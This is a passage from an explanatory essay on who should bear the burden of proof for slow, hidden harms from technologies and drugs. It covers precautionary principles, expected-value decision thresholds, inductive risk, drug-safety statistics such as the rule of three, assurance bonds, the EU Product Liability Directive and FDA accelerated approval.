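Defenders of this view often cite drug approval as a model, but a technology that spreads through a whole society differs from a patient's treatment, which requires consent, has a defined use and can be tested against a comparison group.

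The moral case for reversing the burden of proof is stronger when people cannot refuse the exposure. A patient can hear about a drug's risks and then accept or refuse it, but people cannot refuse a chemical that is already in the water supply, and someone who never buys a car still breathes the exhaust. Sachs relies on this point when he argues that a private choice becomes a public risk if it does serious harm to others.

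Safety is harder to show for a car or a telephone than for a drug. A drug company has to show safety for a particular dose, illness and group of patients. A car or a telephone has no prescribed dose, and its users will find purposes that its inventor never considered. A manufacturer can test a few uses, but it cannot present them as a fair sample of what people will eventually do.

Drug trials also compare people who receive the drug with similar people who do not. For a technology, such a comparison may miss the most important effects, because some of them appear only when nearly everyone has adopted it. Suppose a regulator in 1900 had given cars to 1,000 randomly chosen households. The trial would have revealed crashes and injuries, but not how cities would change once most families drove, because 1,000 cars would have been too few to lead anyone to build a suburb.

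A regulator could introduce the technology in some towns before others and compare the towns. This would capture more of these effects, but would still miss those that cross town boundaries or take a generation to appear. Defenders of the reversed burden can reasonably reply that this is a reason to test early, because once a technology has spread, there may be nobody without it to compare against.

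### Would the rule stop all progress?

The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm argued in a 2002 paper on extending the human lifespan that the precautionary principle cannot coherently justify a pause before people adopt a new technology, according to Ahteensuu's summary in *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (2007). One of their examples is genetically modified plants. Uncertainty about these plants was greatest before anyone had made one, when there were theoretical reasons for concern and no data. A precautionary rule would have stopped the research then, and nobody would have obtained the data to show whether the concerns were justified.

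This is a serious problem for a rule that forbids every step until someone has proved the whole technology safe, but not for a rule that applies to each step separately. Researchers can grow a modified plant in a laboratory, then in a small fenced plot, then in a larger field trial. Each stage puts little at risk and provides evidence about the next. Drug developers also work in stages, testing a drug on animals, then on a few volunteers, then in larger trials.

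Testing in stages works best for harms that appear quickly. When harm is slow, the regulator must either wait decades or allow the next stage without the evidence the earlier one was supposed to provide.

Some critics claim that a precautionary rule would have prevented the development of antibiotics. Sachs replies that American companies have developed them since the 1940s under a system of drug review, and that the country has the world's most innovative pharmaceutical industry. This shows that a reversed burden need not stop innovation, but the example is weaker than it looks. Many of the most important antibiotics, including streptomycin and tetracycline, reached the market under the 1938 law, before it was tightened in 1962. We also can't tell from the industry's success which drugs companies abandoned or how long patients waited for the others.

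### Would the rule forbid itself?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that restrictions carry risks too, so the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates" (2005, quoted in Ahteensuu). For example, a government that bans genetically modified crops may protect an ecosystem, but it may also leave people hungry or lead farmers to use more pesticide.

Sunstein criticizes a principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sachs replies that hardly anyone defends such a principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply from the economist Alan Randall, who argues that the objection tacitly assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. If only serious and credible threats count, the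 principle will often apply to the product but not to restricting it.

Sometimes it will apply to both. The insecticide DDT damages wildlife and may harm human health, but it also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Sachs points out that the negotiators of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricted DDT worldwide but let countries register to keep using it against disease-carrying mosquitoes. To reach this sensible compromise, the negotiators had to compare the two dangers, and a rule about who bears the burden of proof could not have replaced that comparison.

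The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to build the comparison into the principle. His 2014 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* divides any precautionary rule into three parts: a type of harm, a level of evidence that the harm may occur, and a measure to take in response. These parts must be in proportion to one another, which Steel tests in two ways. The rule must be *consistent*, so it cannot also recommend against the measure it proposes. It must also be *efficient*, choosing the least burdensome of the measures that pass the first test.

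DDT shows how the consistency and efficiency tests work. Suppose a rule requires precaution whenever a large number of deaths is possible. The rule is inconsistent because it recommends a complete ban on DDT, which might be killing people, and also recommends against the ban, since malaria might kill people without DDT. A complete ban still fails the consistency test if the rule requires credible scientific evidence of harm, because there is strong evidence that malaria kills people where nobody controls mosquitoes. A ban with an exception for mosquito control can pass. If a cheaper measure would also pass and meet the safety target, the efficiency test favours it.

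Steel's procedure also offers a principled way to decide how much evidence a warning needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first sets a safety target and then adopts the least demanding standard of evidence that produces consistent recommendations. Regulators therefore do not have to choose between proof beyond doubt and mere suspicion.

This answers the charge that every precautionary principle contradicts itself. It helps less with slow, hidden harm, for which the evidence is often thin. If a regulator sets a standard of evidence low enough to include a new drug's possible effects in twenty years, the possible long-term effects of the older drug that patients would take instead may also meet it. To keep the rule consistent, the regulator would have to demand stronger evidence, and the warning about the new drug might no longer meet the standard. The regulator could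 instead require a milder measure, such as long-term monitoring of patients and their children, which is easier to justify on thin evidence. But the company could then start selling the drug before anyone had shown that it is safe.

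## The view that neither side bears a fixed burden

Some people think that in any dispute about hidden harm, neither those who warn of a slow decline nor those who deny it start with the burden of proof. Instead, both sides should estimate the probability of harm, compare how bad a false alarm would be with how bad a missed harm would be, and choose the action with the better outcome on average. For example, a rule about who must prove what gives little help to a regulator comparing a new drug's possible long-term effects with those of the older drug it would replace, because she needs to know how likely each harm is and how bad it would be.

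### Odds in place of burdens

Tomasik argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that a heavy burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions. Suppose a company develops two pesticides and runs one preliminary study of each. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise has to spend as much effort controlling B as A. One who presumes safety until someone proves harm makes the opposite mistake and treats both risks as zero. Tomasik would instead give A a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance. He concedes that such numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it more arbitrary to put both at 1.0.

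His other example is a danger people already live with. Paper mills that bleach with chlorine produce dioxin, a potent carcinogen in laboratory animals. If someone invented an equally cheap bleach with unstudied by-products, a regulator who assumed the worst about them would see no reason to switch, although they would probably be less toxic than dioxin. Tomasik says he is criticizing a popular, simplified version of precaution. Sachs and Steel, who both require credible evidence of a threat, could accept most of what he says.

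Some people who hold this view advise others to state a *prior* (the probability they assign before looking at the evidence in a particular case) and give reasons for it, instead of saying that the other side bears the burden of proof. A doctor in 1950 who put the burden on those who doubted DES was in effect grouping it with the many drugs that pregnant women had taken without apparent harm. A colleague could have grouped it with substances that cause cancer in animals. If both doctors had stated their priors, they could have argued about which comparison was better. But they could also have stated different priors and ended the discussion. To make progress, they would have needed a record of how often similar suspicions had turned out to be right.

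*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) responds to Hahn and Oaksford, who in 2007 questioned whether the legal burden of proof belongs in ordinary argument. A court has to reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must cross. People in a discussion often want only to become more or less confident of something, which requires no threshold. The paper replies that lawyers have long experience of handling burdens, and their methods can still help to analyse everyday arguments. Both points apply to slow decline. Two researchers can argue for years about whether pupils' reading is getting worse without agreeing on a threshold, but a ministry that must decide whether to change how schools teach reading needs one.

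### The threshold for acting

The losses from the two mistakes determine that threshold. Suppose a needless precaution causes a loss of *C*, and an unprevented harm causes *L* more loss than the precaution would have. The table shows each loss relative to the best choice in that situation.

| | Harm is real | There is no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | 0 | *C* |
| **Do nothing** | *L* | 0 |

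If the probability of harm is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, and the precaution costs (1 − *p*)*C*. The precaution is the cheaper choice when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so people should act when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

A town could spend $10 million on a water filter that would prevent $100 million of damage to health if the water is harmful. If the water is harmless, buying the filter wastes $10 million, which is *C*. If the water is harmful, going without the filter costs $100 million but saves $10 million, so *L* is $90 million, or 9*C*. The threshold probability of harm is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If the filter would prevent only half the damage, *L* falls to $40 million and the threshold rises to 20%.

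In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) reaches an equivalent rule for legal decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, zoning and drug approval. He points out that doctors don't decide on surgery by asking only whether the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. They also consider how much the operation would help a patient who needs it and harm one who doesn't. Similarly, an examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing him to carry hazardous substances than before giving him an ordinary licence.

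The probability of harm needed to justify a ban can also be very high. In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Kaplow (2013) imagines an activity that seems 80% likely to be harmful, followed by evidence ten times as likely to appear if the activity is harmful as if it is harmless. The probability of harm rises to almost 98%. But if banning a harmless activity would lose 100 times as much as banning a harmful one would gain, the threshold is 99%, and the government should still permit the activity.

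A court that decides on the balance of probabilities uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts set a much higher threshold. Radford (1988), in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, cites the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, courts should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In a 1969 survey, American judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 89% on average, although the response rate was low. Kaplow warns that the formula cannot be applied directly to trials, because the prospect of punishment also changes how people behave beforehand.

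Kaplow calls the default "immaterial" when the decision concerns future conduct. This is the sharpest difference from the two views that assign a fixed burden. Once prescribing DES became normal practice, a rule that favoured the status quo would have put the burden on those who doubted the drug, but the threshold would have stayed the same because common use changes neither *C* nor *L*. The threshold should have fallen in 1953, when a large trial found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. Patients would then have lost almost nothing by stopping the drug, so even a small probability of harm was reason enough to stop.

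### Thinking a harm unlikely and guarding against it

The threshold for action can be far below the probability at which people would believe the harm is real. Suppose one in twenty suspicions of a certain kind turns out to be right, so the odds of harm start at 1 to 19. A study then produces a result that is three times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the odds triple to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%.

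If *L* is 9*C*, an official should now take the precaution. If a journalist asks her whether the harm is real, she should answer that it probably isn't. These positions are consistent. People buy fire insurance without expecting their houses to burn down. Conversely, if a precaution costs $30 million and would prevent $40 million of damage, *C* is $30 million and *L* is $10 million. The threshold is then 75%, and an official who thinks the harm 60% likely should not take the precaution.

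People who argue about slow decline often treat whether it is happening and whether to take precautions as one question. Showing that pupils' reading is probably stable does not show that schools should do nothing, since a cheap precaution may still be worth taking. Someone who wants the precaution need not claim that reading is getting worse, and she weakens her case if she exaggerates. A precaution is also not evidence of harm. If the official attaches a warning label to a product at 14%, people who later cite the label as proof of danger are mistaking her decision for a finding.

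The consequences of acting or not acting should affect the decision but not the estimated probability of harm, which should depend on the evidence. If nobody has seen any harm, that should lower the probability, and by more if people would have been likely to see the harm if it existed.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the standard of evidence

Some philosophers deny that scientists can reach findings without weighing the consequences of a mistake. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that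 a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

The threshold formula makes Rudner's comparison exact. If releasing a lethal batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer should release a batch only when the probability that it is lethal is below 1 in 1,000. If shipping a defective batch of buckles is about as bad as scrapping a good one, the manufacturer can ship any batch that is more likely than not to be sound.

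In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen defends two objections to Rudner, from the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi. Jeffrey held that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. Levi held that Rudner's argument confuses deciding how to act with deciding what to believe, and that only decisions about action require value judgments. If they are right, a scientist can report a 14% chance of harm and leave someone else to weigh the consequences.

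Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 14% has accepted the hypothesis that 14% is the right figure, and must have judged the evidence for it strong enough. This reply does not show that the consequences of a mistake should have much influence on the figure.

Douglas gives a better reply in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, based on how researchers produce their data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin for two years, kept an unexposed group for comparison, and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Experts could reasonably disagree about what counted as a cancer. Calling too few doubtful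 slides cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is, while calling too many can lead to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent, and its results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

By the time a regulator receives a probability of harm, then, someone may already have decided which way to err, and the same concern may be counted twice. If pathologists call doubtful slides cancerous because missed harms are serious, and the regulator then adopts a low threshold for the same reason, the restrictions will be stricter than that concern justifies. Pathologists could avoid this by reporting the doubtful slides separately, but researchers cannot always pass on their uncertainty this way. Douglas gives the example of studies that rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers and whose error rates are not well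 known. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but concludes that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise governments have to make value judgments.

### When nobody has a trustworthy probability

The main objection to this view is that the probability of slow, hidden harms is the hardest to estimate. Before 1966, one doctor might have put the chance that DES injured children at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 5, and neither could have shown that the other was wrong. With a threshold of 10%, the outcome would have depended on whose guess was used, so the dispute about who bears the burden would have become a dispute about the probability.

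People who reject such numbers need a rule that works without them. One candidate is *maximin*, which selects the option with the least bad worst case. On its own, it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option is worth 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while the other is worth 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because its worst case is 6 rather than 5, even if the first scenario has a 99% chance of occurring.

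The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
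- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

DES met all four of Gardiner's conditions after the 1953 trial. Nobody could reliably estimate the danger to the children. The drug did not prevent miscarriage, so patients gave up nothing by refusing it. Few parents would accept cancer or infertility in a daughter for no benefit, and the animal studies and Laplan's warning made such injuries a realistic possibility. Gardiner's rule would have stopped the prescriptions eighteen years before the FDA acted.

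Gardiner's conditions did not hold in 1948, so his rule would not have applied, even though the evidence of danger was the same as in 1953. Doctors believed that the drug prevented miscarriages, and a woman who had already lost several pregnancies cared a great deal about that benefit. For her, the worst case without the drug might also have been unacceptable. This limits the rule's use, because people who dispute a slow harm usually value what the suspected cause gives them.

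The rule also doesn't entirely avoid probabilities, because calling an outcome realistic is a rough judgment about how likely it is. Hopster notes that other philosophers call this condition the "anti-paranoia requirement" or a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law ignores trifles. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that no single rule of this kind captures what people mean by precaution, and that a few practices from navigation together do better.

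Defenders of estimated probabilities reply that any choice implies rough odds. A town that declines the water filter acts as if the chance of harm were below 10%. Under maximin, the town always buys the filter, as if the harm were certain. Under another rule, *minimax regret*, people avoid the mistake they would regret most. In the table of costs, the regrets for the two possible mistakes are *C* and *L*, so people who follow this rule take the precaution whenever *L* is greater than *C*. They would make the same choices if they put the chance of harm at 50%.

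This reply shows that everyone has to face the question, but it does not answer it, because the odds that a choice implies are not evidence about the world. People don't need a precise figure to decide, however. If the threshold is 1% and every plausible estimate lies between 5% and 40%, they can act without agreeing on an estimate. If the threshold is 10% and the estimates run from 1% to 40%, the comparison of costs does not decide the matter, and better evidence is worth gathering.

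An estimate's unreliability is also not in itself a reason to assume that the danger is greater. In *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, Steglich-Petersen imagines someone in Baltimore who reads that there is an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then wonders whether the forecast was for Chicago. That doubt alone does not make a storm in Baltimore more likely. Very low estimates are different because the true figure can be much higher but only slightly lower. If researchers put the chance of a harm at 1%, but there is a 10% chance that they stopped looking too early and the right figure is 30%, the overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 4%.

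Buchak's *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019) offers a way to be more cautious without ignoring probabilities. She argues that reasonable people differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. Governments do not know how much risk future people would accept, so they should give bad outcomes as much weight as any reasonable person would. One way to do this is to square the probability of the better outcome. In the filter example, if the water has a 95% chance of being harmless, the town would give that outcome a weight of about 90%. The town would then buy the filter once the chance of harm reached about 5%, rather than 10%. Unlike maximin, this method still takes the filter's cost into account, so a town would not buy one if the danger were unlikely enough.

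### Who has to gather the evidence

Comparing costs shows how to act on an estimated probability of harm, but it does not require anyone to improve the estimate. Kaplow explicitly leaves aside the question of who must produce evidence. That question matters a great deal in practice, because a company has little reason to study a product it is already free to sell, and under this rule it can sell any product whose estimated probability of harm is below the threshold. Without a separate duty to investigate, companies will avoid testing products that people already think are probably safe, where a slow harm is most likely to go unnoticed.

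Hay and Spier (1997) show in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that who must produce evidence is logically separate from how sure a court must be. Suppose both parties to a lawsuit know what an undisputed videotape shows, and the defendant expects to lose if nobody produces it. If he withholds it, the court can infer that the tape is against him, whether the court's threshold for proof is 1% or 99%.

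One proposal is to place the burden of proof on whichever party can be expected to meet it at lower cost. In this model, the party with the burden produces evidence only when it supports that party's case, so the expected cost is the cost of producing the evidence multiplied by the chance that it is favourable. Suppose a company could document a product's effects for $5 million, the public could do so for $20 million, and the chance of harm is 10%. The company's evidence would favour it 90% of the time, so giving it the burden has an expected cost of $4.5 million. The public's evidence would favour it 10% of the time, for an expected cost of $2 million. The public should therefore bear the burden, even though its evidence is four times as expensive.

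But this result assumes that both parties already know what the evidence shows. With a slow, hidden harm, nobody knows until someone has done the study, and whoever does it pays the full cost whatever the result. The comparison is then between $5 million and $20 million, so the company should pay. With DES, the manufacturers could have afforded a long study, but hospitals had the records of which mothers had taken the drug, so the cheapest study would have needed both.

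## The view that the burden should be shared and move as evidence comes in

When the evidence about a slow harm is scattered, it makes sense for both sides to carry part of the burden of proof. The cheapest long study of DES, for example, would have needed money from the manufacturers and records from the hospitals. People who take this view want critics to show first that a threat is credible. The proponent of the activity then has to produce data. If the data are reassuring, the proponent gets a limited permission, which regulators tighten or loosen as results arrive.

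A shared and moving burden differs from a reversed one mainly after approval. Under a reversed burden, a company that has met it may keep selling until someone gives the regulator a reason to intervene. Under a shared and moving burden, the company gets permission only for the next stage and has to keep supplying evidence.

### Who shows what, and in what order

In 2007, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposed sharing the burden. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her proposal, anyone who wants to regulate an activity should provide at least some evidence that it might do serious or irreversible harm, and the activity's proponent should supply certain information to get approval. In *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007), Arcuri argues that a reasonable precautionary principle favours decisions that are "iterative and informative over time".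 She denies that such a principle halts technology, because following it helps people understand new technologies better.

The critics' share of the burden is light, but there has to be a standard for what makes a threat credible. International guidance on drug testing contains a workable one. Regulators expect a company to study more patients, or follow them for longer, if there is reason to fear a reaction that develops late. The reason can come from animal studies, experience with chemically related drugs, or properties of the drug already associated with such reactions. A critic of DES in 1948 could have met this standard with ten-year-old animal results.

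A critic can't meet even a light burden of proof if nobody has published anything about a product. Arcuri's proposal partly solves this by requiring the proponent to supply some information in any case, which critics can then check for warning signs.

The economist Alan Randall has a general rule for how strong the response to a credible threat should be, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. If the evidence of a threat exceeds a level *E*, and the threat itself exceeds a level of seriousness *T*, the remedy should exceed a level of strength *R*. By a threat he means a chance of harm, which is more serious when the harm is larger or more likely. In *Remedy*, Randall (2011) includes milder measures than a ban, such as regulating the activity or repairing the damage, and describes as a caricature the assumption, common among critics of precaution, that the remedy must be a ban.

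Randall also wants remedies both to protect people from the threat and to generate evidence about how serious it is and which measures work. The more likely a remedy is to produce such evidence, the weaker the evidence of harm people need before adopting it.

Suppose a few studies link a pesticide to nerve damage. A government could ban it everywhere, or ban it for ten years in half the country's farming districts, chosen by lot. The national ban would protect more people, but nobody would learn much about whether the pesticide was dangerous. The partial ban would let researchers compare the two groups of districts, so under Randall's rule the government could adopt it on weaker evidence.

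People in the other districts could fairly complain that they remain exposed so that researchers have a comparison group. The complaint is strong if the evidence already justifies a national ban. If it does not, the alternative is to leave every district exposed, so the partial ban increases nobody's exposure.

### What regulators know when they approve a long-term drug

Drug approval shows why a single decision is not enough when harm is slow. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out a standard that European, American and Japanese regulators agreed on. It covers drugs that patients take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that are not life-threatening.

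| People who have taken the drug | Number expected |
|---|---|
| For any length of time | About 1,500 |
| For six months | 300 to 600 |
| For one year | 100 |

The guideline's reasoning is that most adverse reactions first occur, and are most frequent, within the first few months of treatment. It acknowledges that some serious reactions may appear only after six months. The figure of 100 is based partly on practical considerations. The guideline does not expect companies to describe reactions that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. It suggests larger studies when a drug's benefit is small, or when healthy people will take it to prevent disease.

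In 2013, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, checked what companies had done for 84 long-term-use drugs that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. For 67 of them (80%), at least 100 people had taken the drug for a year. Most of the others had no usable figure in the public record. For only 25 of the 84 had more than 1,000 people taken the drug for a year.

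They concluded that the guideline's number of long-term patients is too low and proposed a minimum of 1,000 to 1,500. They accepted that much larger trials before approval would be expensive and would keep useful drugs from patients. Even with that many patients, a drug that people take for thirty years would be approved on a year or less of evidence.

### The rule of three

If a study of *n* patients finds no cases of a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the risk to each patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

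(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

With 100 patients, the limit is 3/100, or 3%, which is the figure in the international guideline. With 1,500 patients, it is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If a million people then take the drug, up to 2,000 of them could suffer the reaction, and that would still be consistent with seeing no cases among the 1,500.

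The rule gives an upper limit, and the actual risk may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, notes that if companies use the limit as an estimate, a reaction that nobody saw in the trials can look more common than it is.

The rule is also less useful for illnesses that have other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to enrol 1,250 patients in a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none had liver trouble, the researchers could put the risk below 2.4 in 1,000. But they expected about 16 patients to have liver trouble for other reasons, so they needed a comparison group.

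For slow harm, a study's most important limitation is its length. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a study finds no cases, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a drug causes a cancer that takes at least ten years to appear, a one-year study will find no cases whether it follows 100 patients or a million. Following a million patients would put the upper limit on the risk at 3 in a million, but only for the first year.

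Researchers sometimes add up the time all their patients spent on a drug, so 1,200 patients treated for a month count as 100 patient-years. This is reasonable if the risk is the same in every month of treatment, but if the risk starts in the tenth year, these patients provide no evidence about it.

### Studies after approval

Since longer trials before approval would delay treatment, regulators require more research afterwards. For decades they relied mainly on reports from doctors and patients who suspected that a drug had caused harm. Duijnhoven and colleagues point out that such reports can work for rare reactions but not for common illnesses that take a long time to develop. A doctor whose 60-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a drug. European law has therefore required risk management plans since 2005, in which companies set out how they will fill gaps in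 their knowledge of a new drug. Researchers also search health records automatically for illnesses that are unusually common among a drug's users.

In 2007, researchers who pooled earlier trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, from a starting risk of about 36 in 10,000. A single trial would need about 60,000 patients to detect an increase of that size reliably. In 2010 the EU suspended the drug and the United States restricted it. Three years later, after a re-examination of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. A moving burden is supposed to allow restrictions to loosen as well as tighten when the evidence changes, but by then most doctors had switched to other drugs.

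### Expiry dates and triggers

Permission can also be given for a limited time. Under the EU's 2009 pesticide law, the first approval of an active ingredient lasted at most ten years, after which the manufacturer had to apply again with up-to-date evidence. An expiry date puts the burden of starting the review on the company, whereas without one, someone else has to make the case for reopening the decision.

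An expiry date helps little if the regulator isn't ready for it. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year. A ten-year term is also too short to reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear, so the regulator should not count a clean record at the first renewal as evidence against that harm.

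Another tool is a trigger, a result that both sides agree in advance will change the permission. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 users of a new drug long enough for a rare cancer to appear. Over that period the cancer normally affects 1 person in 30,000, but critics suspect that the drug raises the risk to 1 in 1,000. The researchers should expect three cases if the critics are right and 0.1 if the drug is harmless.

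| Sales stop after | Chance of stopping if the drug is harmful | Chance of stopping if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **One case** | 95% | 10% |
| **Two cases** | 80% | 0.5% |

The parties can choose between these triggers by comparing how bad a missed harm and a false alarm would be. They should choose before the study begins, because once a case appears, the company and its critics each have a stake in whether it is called coincidence or proof. A trigger also commits them in advance to stopping sales even if causation hasn't been proved. But they can agree on a trigger only for a harm that someone has already named.

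### Costanza's assurance bonds

The ecological economist Robert Costanza has long proposed that companies pay a deposit, called an assurance bond, before they start a potentially dangerous activity. He summarises the idea in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The bond would be large enough to cover the worst plausible damage. The company would get parts of it back, with interest, if and when it showed that the damage had not occurred or would be smaller than expected. If damage did occur, the bond would pay for repairs and compensate victims.

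Costanza uses the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as an example. He imagines a scientific panel requiring BP to post a $50 billion bond before drilling. The company could then have declined to drill, or made the well safer and asked for a smaller bond. He notes that the rig lacked a backup shut-off device costing about $500,000. Instead, the public had to prove its losses after the spill, and the law capped what a company might owe.

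For slow harm, a bond also rewards a company for doing research on a product it is already selling. Suppose a company has posted a $50 million bond and will get nothing back if it does no study. If a $5 million study has a 90% chance of showing that the product is safe enough for a full refund, the company's expected net gain from the study is 0.9 × $50 million − $5 million, or $40 million.

The disadvantage is that when harm is slow to appear, the bond ties up the company's money for a long time. If the bond earns 3% a year and the company could have earned 8% elsewhere, a $50 million bond costs it $2.5 million a year, which over twenty years adds up to as much as the bond itself. A large company might accept this, but many small ones could not raise the deposit. Someone also has to estimate the worst case in advance, which is much easier for an oil spill than for a harm that nobody has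 yet observed.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Legislators can also share the burden of proof in court, after an injury. The EU's Product Liability Directive, number 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. But courts must presume some of these things in her favour unless the company disproves them:

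- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs only to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

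The last presumption works much like a shared burden. The injured person makes a credible case, and the company, which usually knows more about the product, has to answer it. The change matters most in countries such as Germany, where a civil judge must ordinarily be convinced of a fact, not merely find it more likely than not.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents.

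Claims normally expire ten years after the company put the particular product on the market. The directive extends this to 25 years if the injury appeared too slowly for the victim to sue in time. That would cover many slow harms, but not all. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears between 20 and 50 years after exposure.

Companies can still escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so a company can't rely on its own failure to read the literature, but it may escape liability if no researcher anywhere had studied the danger. The directive also compensates only certain losses, chiefly injury, damage to property and the destruction of data. Someone whose reading gradually worsened because of a product would have no claim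 unless the decline amounted to a medically recognised injury.

### How often companies deliver the promised studies

A limited permission protects people only if the later evidence arrives and the regulator acts on it. The best test of this is the FDA's accelerated approval programme, which began in 1992. The agency approves some drugs for serious illnesses based on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. In return, the company must complete a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better.

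In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials. Many of these were recent, but 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials five to almost twelve years late.

In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 cancer drug uses that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of them, but the FDA converted 29 to full approval. Companies withdrew ten, and seven remained unresolved after a median of more than six years.

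This record is mixed. Most companies eventually produced results, and some drugs left the market because of those results, which would not have happened under a permanent approval. But these trials measured benefits that show up within a few years. A company that promises to look for a harm that takes twenty years to appear has much longer to fall behind, and its patent will probably have expired by the time the results are due.

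Withdrawing a permission is also harder than refusing one. Patients who believe a drug is helping know what they would lose without it, but the people it would later make ill don't know who they are. In 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to midodrine, which treats a severe drop in blood pressure when a person stands up. By 2010 the agency still didn't have the required evidence of benefit, and it proposed to withdraw the drug. About 100,000 Americans had received prescriptions for it the year before. Patients and doctors protested, and the FDA left it on sale.

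The manufacturer can resist too. The FDA approved Makena, a hormone injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial published in 2019 found that it did not work. The agency proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress responded to such delays in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also made the approval easier to withdraw. A stricter rule would end the approval automatically if the results did not arrive on time. That would give companies a strong reason to finish their trials, but patients would bear much of the penalty for a company's delay.

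Regulators can reduce this problem by limiting how many people use a product at first. Fewer people then depend on it, and researchers still have an unexposed group to study. But for a harm that takes twenty years to appear, the limit would have to last about twenty years, and everyone outside the first group would go without the product's benefits.

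## What it proves that no decline has been detected

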